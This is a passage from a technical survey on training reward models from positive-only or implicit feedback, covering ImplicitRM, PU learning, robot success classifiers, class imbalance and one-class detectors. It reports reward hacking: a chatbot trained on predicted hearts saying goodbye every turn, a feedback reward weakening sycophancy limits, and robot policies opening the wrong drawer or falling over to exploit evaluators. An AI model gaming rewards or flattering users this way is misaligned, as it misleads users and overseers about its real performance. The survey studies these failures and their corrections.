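| Good answers | 600 | 900 |
| Copied answers | 300 | 90 |
| Score if silence counts as bad | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Score divided by the average propensity, 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Score divided by the style's own propensity | 0.60 | 0.90 |

An evaluator that treats silence as rejection learns to predict how often answers are copied, so it scores drafts above advice even though the advice is good more often. Of the 910 advice answers that nobody copied, 810 are good, so 89% of those negative labels are false, compared with 43% for drafts. The standard PU correction, which uses the average propensity, still ranks drafts above advice and gives drafts an impossible 1.15 probability of being good. In a GRPO group with two answers of each style, the uncorrected scores give each draft an advantage of +1 and each piece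 of advice an advantage of −1.

The damage depends on differences in propensity between answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts, such as users copying lists of facts more often than emotional support, largely cancel in GRPO.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an uncorrected reward model that Meta trained on real user reactions. It predicts whether an answer from the Meta AI chatbot will receive a heart, with hearts labeled 1 and silence labeled 0. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. Hearts were concentrated in areas such as companionship and personal writing, and users often left them at the end of a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model also penalized some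 appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

### Four hidden groups

For each answer, ImplicitRM estimates the probability r that the user is satisfied and the probability t that the user acts on that judgment. Answers fall into four groups, depending on whether the user is satisfied and whether they act, and only the group where a satisfied user acts can be identified from the log.

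| Group | Satisfied | Acts | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copy |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Silence |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Silence |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Silence |

A "negative and active" user is one who would have copied a better answer. The method assumes that, for a given answer, satisfaction and acting are independent, so the probability of a copy is rt and the probability of silence is 1 − rt. Training looks for the values of r and t that make the observed log most likely.

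Because the groups are hidden, ImplicitRM maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood by alternating between two steps, a scheme known as expectation-maximization. The first step uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability w that the user was satisfied. For a copied answer, w is 1. For a silent one,

w = r(1 − t) / (1 − rt)

The second step holds w fixed and updates r to reduce

−w log r − (1 − w) log(1 − r)

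A matching loss updates t. For advice, the correct values are r = 0.9 and t = 0.1, so the formula gives w = 0.81/0.91 = 0.89. This is the share of good answers among the answers that got no click in the example. After training, r serves as the reward.

### What "unbiased" means here

Wang and colleagues prove that the loss for r is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The average w for an answer then combines the copies and the silences:

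rt × 1 + (1 − rt) × r(1 − t)/(1 − rt) = r

On average, then, each answer counts as good exactly as often as it satisfies users. But computing the true group probabilities requires the true r, which training is supposed to find.

The same algebra works for wrong values of r and t. Advice has a copy rate of 0.09, which fits r = 0.9 and t = 0.1, but also r = 0.3 and t = 0.3. In the second case the average w is 0.3, so training does not push r away from 0.3. At one extreme, r = 0.09 and t = 1, which treats every silence as rejection. Bekker and Davis (2018) warn about this solution, which explains the observed data perfectly, in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*. At the other extreme, r = 1 and t = 0.09, which means that every answer is good and users seldom react.

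Bekker and colleagues had already examined a loss with the same weights and found that it can be biased, since an evaluator that calls everything good gets a loss of zero. ImplicitRM's frozen weights stop training from lowering the loss by changing w directly, but they don't rule out an evaluator that calls everything good. Bekker and colleagues recommend a different loss when the propensities are known. Each labeled example with propensity e counts as 1/e positives and 1 − 1/e negatives. In the example, the 90 copied pieces of advice count as 900 positives and −810 negatives. Adding the 910 silent answers as negatives gives 100 negatives, the true number of bad answers.

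### Conditions for telling quality from propensity

When the propensities are unknown, separating them from quality requires further assumptions. Bekker and Davis give two that are sufficient together. The propensity must depend only on a known subset of the features, and among examples that share those features, some identifiable ones must always be good. Suppose copying depends only on whether an answer is a draft or advice, and one identifiable kind of advice is always good. If users copy that kind 10% of the time, the propensity for all advice is 10%.

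Restricting the shape of the two functions can also be enough to recover them. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves this for the case where r and t are each a logistic function of a weighted sum of the features. Even then, the data doesn't show which function is quality and which is propensity.

Web search has a similar problem, because users click a result only if they notice it as well as find it relevant. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, treat each position on the results page as a point in a graph and connect two positions if the same item has appeared in both. They prove that relevance can be recovered from clicks, up to a constant factor, if and only if the graph is connected. If it isn't, engineers can connect it by swapping items between positions. A chatbot developer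 could similarly show the same answers with and without a prominent copy button. This would measure the effect of the button, but it wouldn't separate the effect of an answer's wording on copying from the effect of its quality.

ImplicitRM doesn't impose any of these conditions. Small neural networks compute both r and t from the same representation of the full answer, and swapping r and t leaves the likelihood unchanged. Wang and colleagues state no restriction that would distinguish r from t, so their theorem doesn't establish that training finds the right r.

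### Experiments on simulated silence

Wang and colleagues simulated user reactions from three public datasets with explicit ratings. HelpSteer has about 37,000 answers rated for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of answers to about 64,000 prompts, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues rated for the severity of possible harm. They split each dataset's answers into good and bad at the median rating, then hid the labels of some good answers. The test sets kept all their labels.

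The evaluators are small networks on top of a frozen language model already trained as a reward model. The main measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. The comparison covers 15 other methods, including propensity-based corrections such as SDR, PU methods such as the non-negative estimator and LaGAM, and SelectMix, a method for noisy labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
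|---|---|---|---|
| Silence as rejection | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| SDR | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Non-negative PU | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although SelectMix had a lower mean absolute error on the first two. ImplicitRM also beat the uncorrected loss when built on five other language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its advantage shrank as more good answers drew reactions. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² fell from about 0.65 when 10% of good answers drew a reaction to about 0.10 when 90% did.

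These results provide little evidence about the second problem, though, because Wang and colleagues hid the good labels at random, so every good answer had the same propensity, as standard PU learning assumes. Their simulated users also acted less often on bad answers, but this doesn't change the data, because a bad answer gets no label either way. Accuracy fell when they froze the estimate of t, which they take as evidence that propensities vary. In this simulation, accuracy more likely fell because t was frozen at an unsuitable value.

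The other ablation is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues set the probability of the "positive and passive" group to zero, which makes w zero for every silent answer. As described, this turns the loss for r into the uncorrected loss, so the two should perform about equally. On UltraFeedback, however, the ablated version reached an R² of 0.446, compared with 0.146 for the uncorrected loss. That difference is 80% of ImplicitRM's lead over the uncorrected loss on this dataset, and it presumably comes from tuning or another training detail.

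R² also penalizes errors that don't affect GRPO. If half the answers are good and half of those get no feedback, an ideal uncorrected evaluator scores good answers 0.5 and bad ones 0. It ranks them perfectly, but its R² is 0.5. GRPO normalizes the scores, so they produce the same advantages as perfect scores would.

Wang and colleagues did test the effect on later training. They trained two policies for 20 GRPO steps with evaluators fitted to PKU-SafeRLHF, and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether the policies' responses to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe responses was:

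| Benchmark | Silence as rejection | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 83.8% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| StrongReject | 90.1% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 76.5% | 84.1% | 88.3% |

The smaller Qwen3-4B also did best with ImplicitRM on all three. The judge counts any refusal as safe, so a policy that refused everything would score 100%. Wang and colleagues report no helpfulness scores for the trained policies and no safety scores from before training, so more frequent refusals could explain part of the gains.

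### When the policy optimizes for reactions

ImplicitRM treats every positive signal as correct. But users can click by accident, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to future work, or copy a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Han and colleagues found that their heart-based evaluator was poor at distinguishing factual from nonfactual answers. Other signals might reveal more about silent users. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), mouse-movement data made reward models much better at predicting preferences on a small dataset of 695 comparisons.

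The answers in ImplicitRM's training data also came from models that weren't trying to score well with it, and 20 steps against a frozen evaluator leave little time for exploits to develop. Meta's experiment ran for about 10,000 steps. Beforehand, the evaluator's average score had tracked the actual rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95, but none of those versions had been trained directly on it. Han and colleagues then trained two policies on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts:

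| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn. The evaluator correctly predicted that goodbyes attract hearts, so this exploit worked on real users too. A policy can earn more reactions by giving better answers or by giving answers that users are more likely to react to regardless of quality, such as goodbyes. Explicit negative feedback doesn't necessarily prevent such problems. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

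In principle, ImplicitRM's t could account for a goodbye's tendency to draw reactions, leaving r as a measure of quality. But if r still partly reflects users' propensity to react, training a policy on r will favor answers that provoke reactions. Refitting the evaluator on the new policy's answers would help if users saw them, because good ones could then become positives, which never happens in GAIL. The propensities would change with the policy, however, so t would need refitting too.

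If no user saw the new answers, as in most training loops, their true propensity would be zero. The formula then gives w = r, so their silence carries no information about quality. If a developer logged them as ordinary silences, the ambiguity between r and t would return. A low t or a low r for anything that looks like the policy's writing would explain the missing copies equally well. The low t would be harmless, but the low r would penalize the policy's good answers for their source.

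## Robot success classifiers: few positives against many negatives

A robotics lab has no users whose reactions could serve as positives, and recording full demonstrations takes time and skill. Photographing the finished task, such as a mug on a coaster, is easier. A developer can train a classifier to tell these photographs from other camera images and use the classifier's estimated probability of success as the robot's reward. The photographs show only the result, so the robot can find its own way to achieve it.

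The classifier also needs negatives. The simplest method is to collect some failures in advance, train the classifier once and freeze it. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that the policy can then exploit the classifier unless these failures cover everywhere the robot could go.

### Every visited state becomes a negative

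Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed getting the negatives from the robot instead. Their method, VICE, repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
2. Train the classifier to separate the success examples from the visited states.
3. Update the policy with the classifier's log-odds, log D − log(1 − D), as the reward.

This is the GAIL loop with examples of the outcome in place of full demonstrations, so exploits soon end up among the negatives.

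Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, on equal numbers of success states and states from a random policy. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs on three simulated tasks, with a reward at every time step.

| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
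| Four-legged robot walking to a goal | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 meters from its goal, so it barely moved with the frozen classifier. But that classifier's only failure examples were random movements, and better negatives would have made it a stronger baseline. VICE even beat the true success signal on two tasks. The score from VICE's classifier can rise as the robot gets closer to the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the robot reaches the goal region.

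### From simulation to a real arm

VICE needed up to 10,000 success examples and millions of robot steps, which is impractical on real hardware. Singh and colleagues reduced the number of steps by reusing earlier states from a replay pool, and the number of examples by starting with only 80 success images per task. At fixed intervals, the system also showed a person the image that the classifier had scored highest since the last question and asked whether it showed a success. If the person said yes, the system added the image to the positives. Otherwise it remained a negative.

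They tested four methods on a real arm, with ten trials for each success rate:

| Task | Training time | Questions | Classifier trained once | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

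Ten trials are too few to distinguish the methods in the middle columns with much confidence, but the combined method also did best in simulation, where Singh and colleagues repeated each training run five times.

Asking about the highest-scoring images is efficient because they include both the exploits and the false negatives. But a "yes" only partly corrects a false negative, because the published algorithm keeps the image in the replay pool, where classifier training can still sample it as a negative.

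### When the robot reaches the goal

By the end of the cloth task, the replay pool held about 25,000 images, compared with 80 original positives and at most 50 that the person had confirmed. As the robot improves, more of the images in the pool show a finished task and are therefore false negatives.

Balanced batches, which contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, limit the damage. Suppose that the classifier can only tell finished from unfinished tasks, and that a share f of the negatives show finished ones. In a balanced batch, the probability that an image of a finished task is a positive is

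1 / (1 + f)

Even if every negative shows a success, a classifier trained on balanced batches gives a finished task a probability of ½ and an unfinished task 0. With k negatives for every positive, the probability for a finished task is 1 / (1 + kf), where f is the fraction of negatives that show a success. If half of them do, a finished task gets 0.67 in a balanced batch, but only 0.02 when negatives outnumber positives by 100 to 1.

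This protection fails if the classifier can tell the developer's photographs from the robot's own images, for instance by memorizing all 80. It can then reject the robot's successes whatever the ratio of positives to negatives. Singh and colleagues made memorizing harder with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images and their labels. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023), which uses the last frames of demonstrations as positives, calls such regularization critical. Early in training, the classifier can tell the robot's states from goal states much more easily than the robot can reach the goal.

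### Class imbalance as a shift in the score

Class imbalance is a large difference between the numbers of positive and negative training examples. It makes accuracy uninformative. With 1,000 positives and 100,000 negatives, a classifier that rejects everything is right 99% of the time.

The imbalance also lowers every ideal score by the logarithm of the number of negatives per positive, which is 4.61 here. In the earlier worked example, the common good answer G1 had a score of 2.19, or a probability of 0.90. With this imbalance, its score drops to −2.42 and its probability to 0.08, although the answer is as good as before.

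The shift also grows as the training loop runs. With 80 positives and no balancing, it is −2.30 after 800 visited states, −4.61 after 8,000 and −5.74 after 25,000. The classifier's probabilities would keep falling even if the robot's behavior didn't change.

Every output's score moves by the same amount, so GRPO cancels the shift if the reward is the log-odds score. The pairwise loss avoids the shift because every comparison contains one positive and one negative, however large the pool is. Fu and colleagues note that a constant offset can't change the best policy if all episodes have the same length.

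The shift does matter if the reward is the probability itself, because the sigmoid function compresses high and low scores by different amounts. Suppose a GRPO group contains three answers whose scores from balanced data are 4, 2 and 0:

| Score from balanced data | Advantage, scores as rewards | Advantage, probabilities from balanced data | Advantage, probabilities with 100 negatives per positive |
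|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.94 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| 0 | −1.22 | −1.39 | −0.89 |

The middle answer has zero advantage at any class ratio when scores are the rewards. If probabilities are used instead, the update makes that answer more likely when the data is balanced and less likely when the data is imbalanced.

Fixed thresholds have a similar problem. On balanced data, a threshold of 0.5 accepts any output that is more common among the positives than among the negatives. With 100 negatives per positive, it accepts only outputs that are more than 100 times as common among the positives as among the negatives.

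Some methods choose the class weights so that the classifier's output has a particular meaning. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) weights positives by the overall probability of success and negatives by 1. The ideal classifier's odds then equal the probability that the robot will solve the task in the future. If the class ratio changed and the weights were not adjusted, the odds would no longer equal that probability.

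### A constant reward and the length of an episode

Many robot tasks end early, for example when the robot falls over or finishes. The policy collects no reward after that, so adding a constant to every step changes the total reward by an amount that depends on the episode's length. With a shift of −4.61 per step, ending an episode 40 steps early avoids a penalty of about 184, so a robot can learn to fall over. A positive constant rewards the robot for staying active, even if it never finishes the task.

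*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that common imitation rewards have such a bias even when the classifier trains on balanced batches. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it favors long episodes, while log D is never positive and favors short ones. The log-odds reward can have either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training because the classifier easily recognizes the untrained policy.

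They illustrate the problem with a task that has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy moves from state 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. For that policy, the ideal D is ½ for the move from 1 to 2, ⅔ for the move to the goal and 0 for the move back. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

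In another test, Kostrikov and colleagues left the evaluator untrained, so it gave every action a D of 0.5 and a reward of 0.69. A simulated one-legged robot, which has to stay upright to keep collecting rewards, still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than behavioral cloning. Good performance on a task where staying upright keeps the rewards coming is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator has learned anything.

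They fix this by treating the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever and having the evaluator learn a reward for it. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a constant reward c on every step adds up to c / (1 − γ). With the new state included, every episode receives this total however early it ends, so the constant no longer affects the policy. On simulated arm tasks with human demonstrations, a policy trained on −log(1 − D) without this fix failed completely despite 600 demonstrations, while their full method learned quickly.

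### Correcting the shift without new positives

There are three standard ways to remove the shift:

- **Reweighting** multiplies the loss on each positive by the number of negatives per positive, which is 100 in the example.
- **Resampling** changes how often each class appears in a batch. Full balancing removes the shift. *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning* (2019) only ensures that at least 20% of the examples are positive, which limits the shift to −1.39.
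- **Logit adjustment** corrects the score directly ("logit" is another name for it). The developer can add 4.61 to the score after training, or train with σ(s − 4.61) in place of σ(s), so that s itself learns the balanced value.

*Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) explains the training version using gradients, which determine how strongly each data point changes the network. At a score of zero, each positive in the example pushes the score up with a strength of 0.99 and each negative pushes it down with a strength of 0.0099, so the total strength is 990 for each class.

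All three methods lead to the same ideal score, so using two at once overcorrects. If a developer balances the batches and also adds 4.61, an output that is equally common in both classes gets a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.5. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) measured the effect on images in 100 classes, with an imbalance ratio of 100. All the results also use the paper's own image augmentation method.

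| Correction | Overall accuracy | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 45.8% | 64.3% | 49.7% | 18.2% |
| Logit adjustment | 47.2% | 62.4% | 48.8% | 26.1% |
| Both | 45.0% | 48.7% | 51.0% | 31.4% |

Using both helped the rare classes but hurt the common ones more. Even so, accuracy on the rare classes never passed 31.4%. Having few examples of a class does separate harm that correcting the ratio can't undo. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes the training examples of each class look like the ones the model is later used on. A handful of training examples can't cover the range of those later ones.

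More refined corrections do little to change this. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the class shares from the trained model's predictions instead of counting examples. Applying this to a dozen existing results raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

The same limit applies to a fixed set of success images. With 80 positives and 25,000 negatives, reweighting makes each positive count as much as 312 negatives. The positives still don't show the mug in a different light or at a different angle, and the extra weight makes the classifier more likely to memorize them. Singh and colleagues' questions help more because every "yes" adds a new positive from the robot's own camera. The positive-unlabeled correction also uses the robot's images, since it doesn't treat them all as failures.

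Another approach is to make the classifier less certain about unfamiliar states. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) used balanced batches, but a fully trained classifier still gave nearly every state outside the goal a probability close to zero, so the reward didn't guide the policy toward the goal. Stopping the training early or penalizing large weights produced misleading peaks in the reward.

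Their method adds the state in question to the data twice, once as a success and once as a failure, and trains a classifier on each version. The reward depends on how well each classifier can fit the added label. If the classifiers treated every state separately, a state that appeared m times as a positive and n times as a negative would get

(m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

A new state gets 0.5, while a state that has appeared 98 times as a negative and never as a positive gets 0.01, so the policy has a reason to explore. Training two classifiers for every state would take far too long, so Li and colleagues train a network in advance to approximate the result.

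### Failures made from successful recordings

Robotics researchers still use frozen classifiers, but with better negatives. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains its classifiers once, and for some tasks adds examples of the kinds of images the classifier gets wrong. *PAKT* (2026) uses about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task, including half-inserted parts and memory modules touching the wrong slot. At that ratio, the shift is only −0.69. But someone has to collect these images again for every new task.

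General-purpose reward models avoid this by scoring a video of the robot against a written instruction. Large robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so failures have to come from elsewhere. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) creates them by playing videos backward. A video of a robot grasping a cup, followed by the same frames in reverse, looks like the robot dropping it. The model learns to predict progress from 0 to 1, and the target falls during the reversed part.

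The researchers had the model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts on new simulated tasks. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct order, which fell to 0.56 when they trained the model without reversed videos. Policies trained with the full model reached 79% success on eight new simulated tasks, about twice the rate of the best alternative. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%.

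A person also judged when the robot had succeeded, which ended the episode and earned the robot a bonus. In simulation, training with this bonus alone produced almost no successes, so the robot's success depended mostly on the learned reward. Zhang and colleagues considered replacing the person with a threshold on the model's output, but the range of its rewards varies too much between new tasks.

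In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) change the instruction instead of the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success for "place the pepper on the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Their models rate each attempt from 1 to 5.

| Training data for the smaller model | Average error, whole benchmark | Average error, real robot attempts with human scores |
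|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any manufactured failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The manufactured failures greatly reduced the error on the whole benchmark but made no difference on the real attempts. Most of the benchmark comes from the same relabeling and shortening, though people checked those examples. The improvement is therefore partly due to the model learning to recognize the kinds of failures it trained on. Lee and colleagues conclude instead that real failures from a single type of robot are too narrow a training set for the wider range of failures in the benchmark.

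Their larger model did work as a reward on a real robot arm. It raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, compared with 75% and 90% when a person gave the rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

*DenseReward* (2026) argues that shortening videos and changing instructions never shows the model a new physical failure, so it generates collisions, missed grasps and dropped objects instead. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add real failures to reversed videos and mismatched instructions. They pair a failed attempt with a successful one and train the model to prefer the success, so nobody has to score how far the failure got.

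Robometer also predicts success for each frame, which brings back class imbalance. Only the last of a successful video's eight frames counts as a success, and seven negatives per positive would shift the score by −1.95. Liang and colleagues reweight every batch to correct this. Some operators keep recording after the robot has finished, which would mislabel frames of the finished task as negatives, so the researchers watched ten videos from each data source to find out when the task ends.

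### Reward hacking with manufactured negatives

These models still leave room for reward hacking. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained simulated policies to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and counted how often they opened the upper one instead. The policies started with 17.2% successes and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures. Training changed these rates, in percentage points, as follows:

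| Reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on edited video | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Both reward models had trained on videos with mismatched instructions, which should have taught them that the right action on the wrong object is a failure. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise and missed the problem.

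Robometer's overall accuracy also hid the problem, because most of the negatives were failures that made little progress and were easy to recognize. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54%.

The training recipe published with Robometer ends an episode when the predicted probability of success passes 0.6. In one set of attempts, the prediction passed 0.6 in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes. Reweighting can't fix this because it shifts every score by a constant, which doesn't change which attempts score higher.

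Luo and colleagues instead edited the video before scoring it, putting every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position. An attempt that opened the upper drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. The edit also worked on a real arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer but only to 10.8% with the edited video. The edit requires knowing which objects the instruction refers to and being able to redraw the scene without the other changes. Both reward models stayed frozen in these experiments. Refitting them as in VICE would add the wrong-drawer attempts to the negatives, but also the policy's growing number of successes.

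## Detectors trained on good examples alone

One-class classification trains the evaluator only on good examples, and the evaluator rejects whatever doesn't resemble them. Because the policy's outputs aren't used in training, its successes can't be treated as failures there. This approach suits tasks like monitoring jet engines, where engineers have plenty of normal data but can't collect an example of every future failure.

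### Drawing a boundary around the positives

A classic method is the one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999. It turns each example x into a list of numbers φ(x) and accepts x if the weighted sum w·φ(x) reaches a threshold t. Training on n positives minimizes

½‖w‖² − t + (1 / νn) × sum over positives of max{0, t − w·φ(x)}

The second term favors a high threshold, which keeps the accepted region small. The third penalizes positives that fall outside the region. The developer limits their share by setting ν, a number between 0 and 1. The first term prevents the method from raising the threshold just by scaling up w. The boundary separates the positives from the origin, the point where every number is zero, so the origin acts as the only negative.

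The developer has to choose φ in advance. As Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) point out in *DROCC*, this is difficult for images and speech. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, let a neural network learn the features instead. Their method, Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), maps each input x to a point f(x) and pulls the positives toward a fixed center a by minimizing

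mean over positives of ‖f(x) − a‖² + a penalty on large weights

The farther an input lands from the center, the more anomalous it is.

This loss does not penalize the network for accepting too much. The last layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds a constant, the bias. If the weights are all zero and the bias equals the center a, the network maps every input to the center and the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. This failure, called collapse, gives nonsense the same score as a demonstration. All the responses in a GRPO group would then get the same score, leaving no differences to learn from.

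Ruff and colleagues found that the network must meet certain conditions to avoid collapse. One condition, which Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) mention in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification*, is to use only activation functions with unbounded outputs. A unit with a bounded output can get stuck at its limit and act as a bias. Developers also remove the network's actual biases, but Goyal and colleagues think such measures are often insufficient in practice.

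### Every detector assumes a background

Ordinary classifiers don't collapse in this way because they also have to reject the negatives. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that one-class methods also rely on a choice of negatives, but leave it unstated.

One definition of an anomaly starts from the common idea that anomalies lie where the normal data is sparse. Sparsity is relative, so the definition compares the normal data with a chosen background distribution μ. An example x is anomalous if p(x)/μ(x), its share of the normal data divided by its share of the background, is at most a threshold ρ.

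An ordinary classifier can also be trained on the positives, with ρ negatives drawn from μ for every positive. As with the robot success classifiers, an ideal classifier with a threshold of 0.5 accepts x exactly when p(x)/μ(x) is above ρ, so it draws the same boundary as the anomaly detector. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a sequence of detectors approaches the right boundary if and only if its classification error approaches the minimum. The proof assumes that examples exactly at the threshold have zero probability under μ.

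A one-class score is a density ratio, like the evaluator's score in the training loop, but it uses a fixed background distribution instead of the distribution of the policy's outputs. Several standard methods, such as Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbor density estimates, implicitly use a uniform background.

What counts as uniform depends on how the developer measures the data. Suppose answers can have up to 1,000 words and 5% of the good ones have ten or fewer. A background that is uniform over length puts 1% of its answers in that range, which gives short answers a density ratio of 5. A background that is uniform over the logarithm of length puts a third of its answers there, which gives a ratio of 0.15. With ρ at 1, a detector using the first background accepts short answers and one using the second rejects them, although both learned from the same good answers.

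A fixed background prevents the drift in the earlier three-answer example. The table compares the scores under a uniform background with those from the second round, when the policy answered G2 80% of the time.

| Output | Share of positives | Score, uniform background | Score, policy's outputs as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 (good, common) | 0.89 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| G2 (good, rare) | 0.10 | −1.20 | −2.08 |
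| B (bad) | 0.01 | −3.51 | −2.30 |

With the uniform background, G2 stays 2.30 above B whatever the policy does. In a GRPO group with one G1, eight G2s and one B, the advantages are 2.19, 0.01 and −2.28, so the update no longer penalizes G2, which is a correct answer. But a good answer that no expert gave has a density ratio of zero, the same as nonsense. The background also never changes, so the policy's exploits never become negative examples.

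A uniform background is also a poor choice for complex data. Chong and colleagues note that it suffers from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the number of samples needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Nearly every random string of characters is gibberish, so a text classifier trained against such strings could succeed just by recognizing language.

Evaluating a detector also requires a background. Steinwart and colleagues strongly believe that no method can estimate from positives alone, with guaranteed accuracy, how far a detector's boundary is from the right one. Once developers choose a background, they can compare detectors by classification error.

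### Random Expert Distillation

Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Random Expert Distillation*, used one-class classification to reward a robot for staying where the expert has been. Their method, RED, works as follows:

1. Create a neural network with random weights and freeze it. It turns each pair of a state and an action into a list of arbitrary numbers.
2. Train a second network to predict those numbers on the expert's recordings.
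3. Give the robot a reward of exp(−σ × squared prediction error), with σ chosen so that the expert's own actions mostly earn close to 1.

The second network predicts well near the expert's data and poorly elsewhere, so its error measures how unfamiliar a situation is. If it learned to copy the first network perfectly, the error would be zero everywhere and the reward would be the same for every situation. Wang and colleagues report that this didn't happen with standard training. RED thus relies on the second network not generalizing too far, which takes the place of an explicit background.

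Xu and Denil's reliability detector was also meant to detect unfamiliar states, but it used the robot's states as unlabeled data. RED's reward stays fixed throughout training, so a successful robot can't cause its own successes to lose their reward. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found in a simple test problem that GAIL's evaluator treated the policy's correct actions as wrong, and that a large evaluator gradually overfit and gave arbitrary rewards.

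They then compared the methods on five simulated control tasks, using four expert recordings per task. The table gives the average return over 50 evaluation runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Task | GAIL | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,614 ± 7 | 3,626 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 4,516 ± 549 | 3,072 ± 85 |
| Reacher (arm) | −32 ± 40 | −10 ± 5 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 4,878 ± 2,848 | 4,481 ± 21 |
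| Ant (four legs) | 3,187 ± 904 | 3,553 ± 349 |

RED gave more consistent results than GAIL, but its average was clearly worse on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it also had to start from a policy trained by behavioral cloning, while GAIL could start from a random one.

The shape of the reward helps explain this. When σ times the error is 1, the reward is 0.37, but when it is 10, the reward is only 0.00005. A robot far from the expert's states receives almost no reward whichever way it moves. Wang and colleagues suspect that GAIL's changing reward encourages more exploration.

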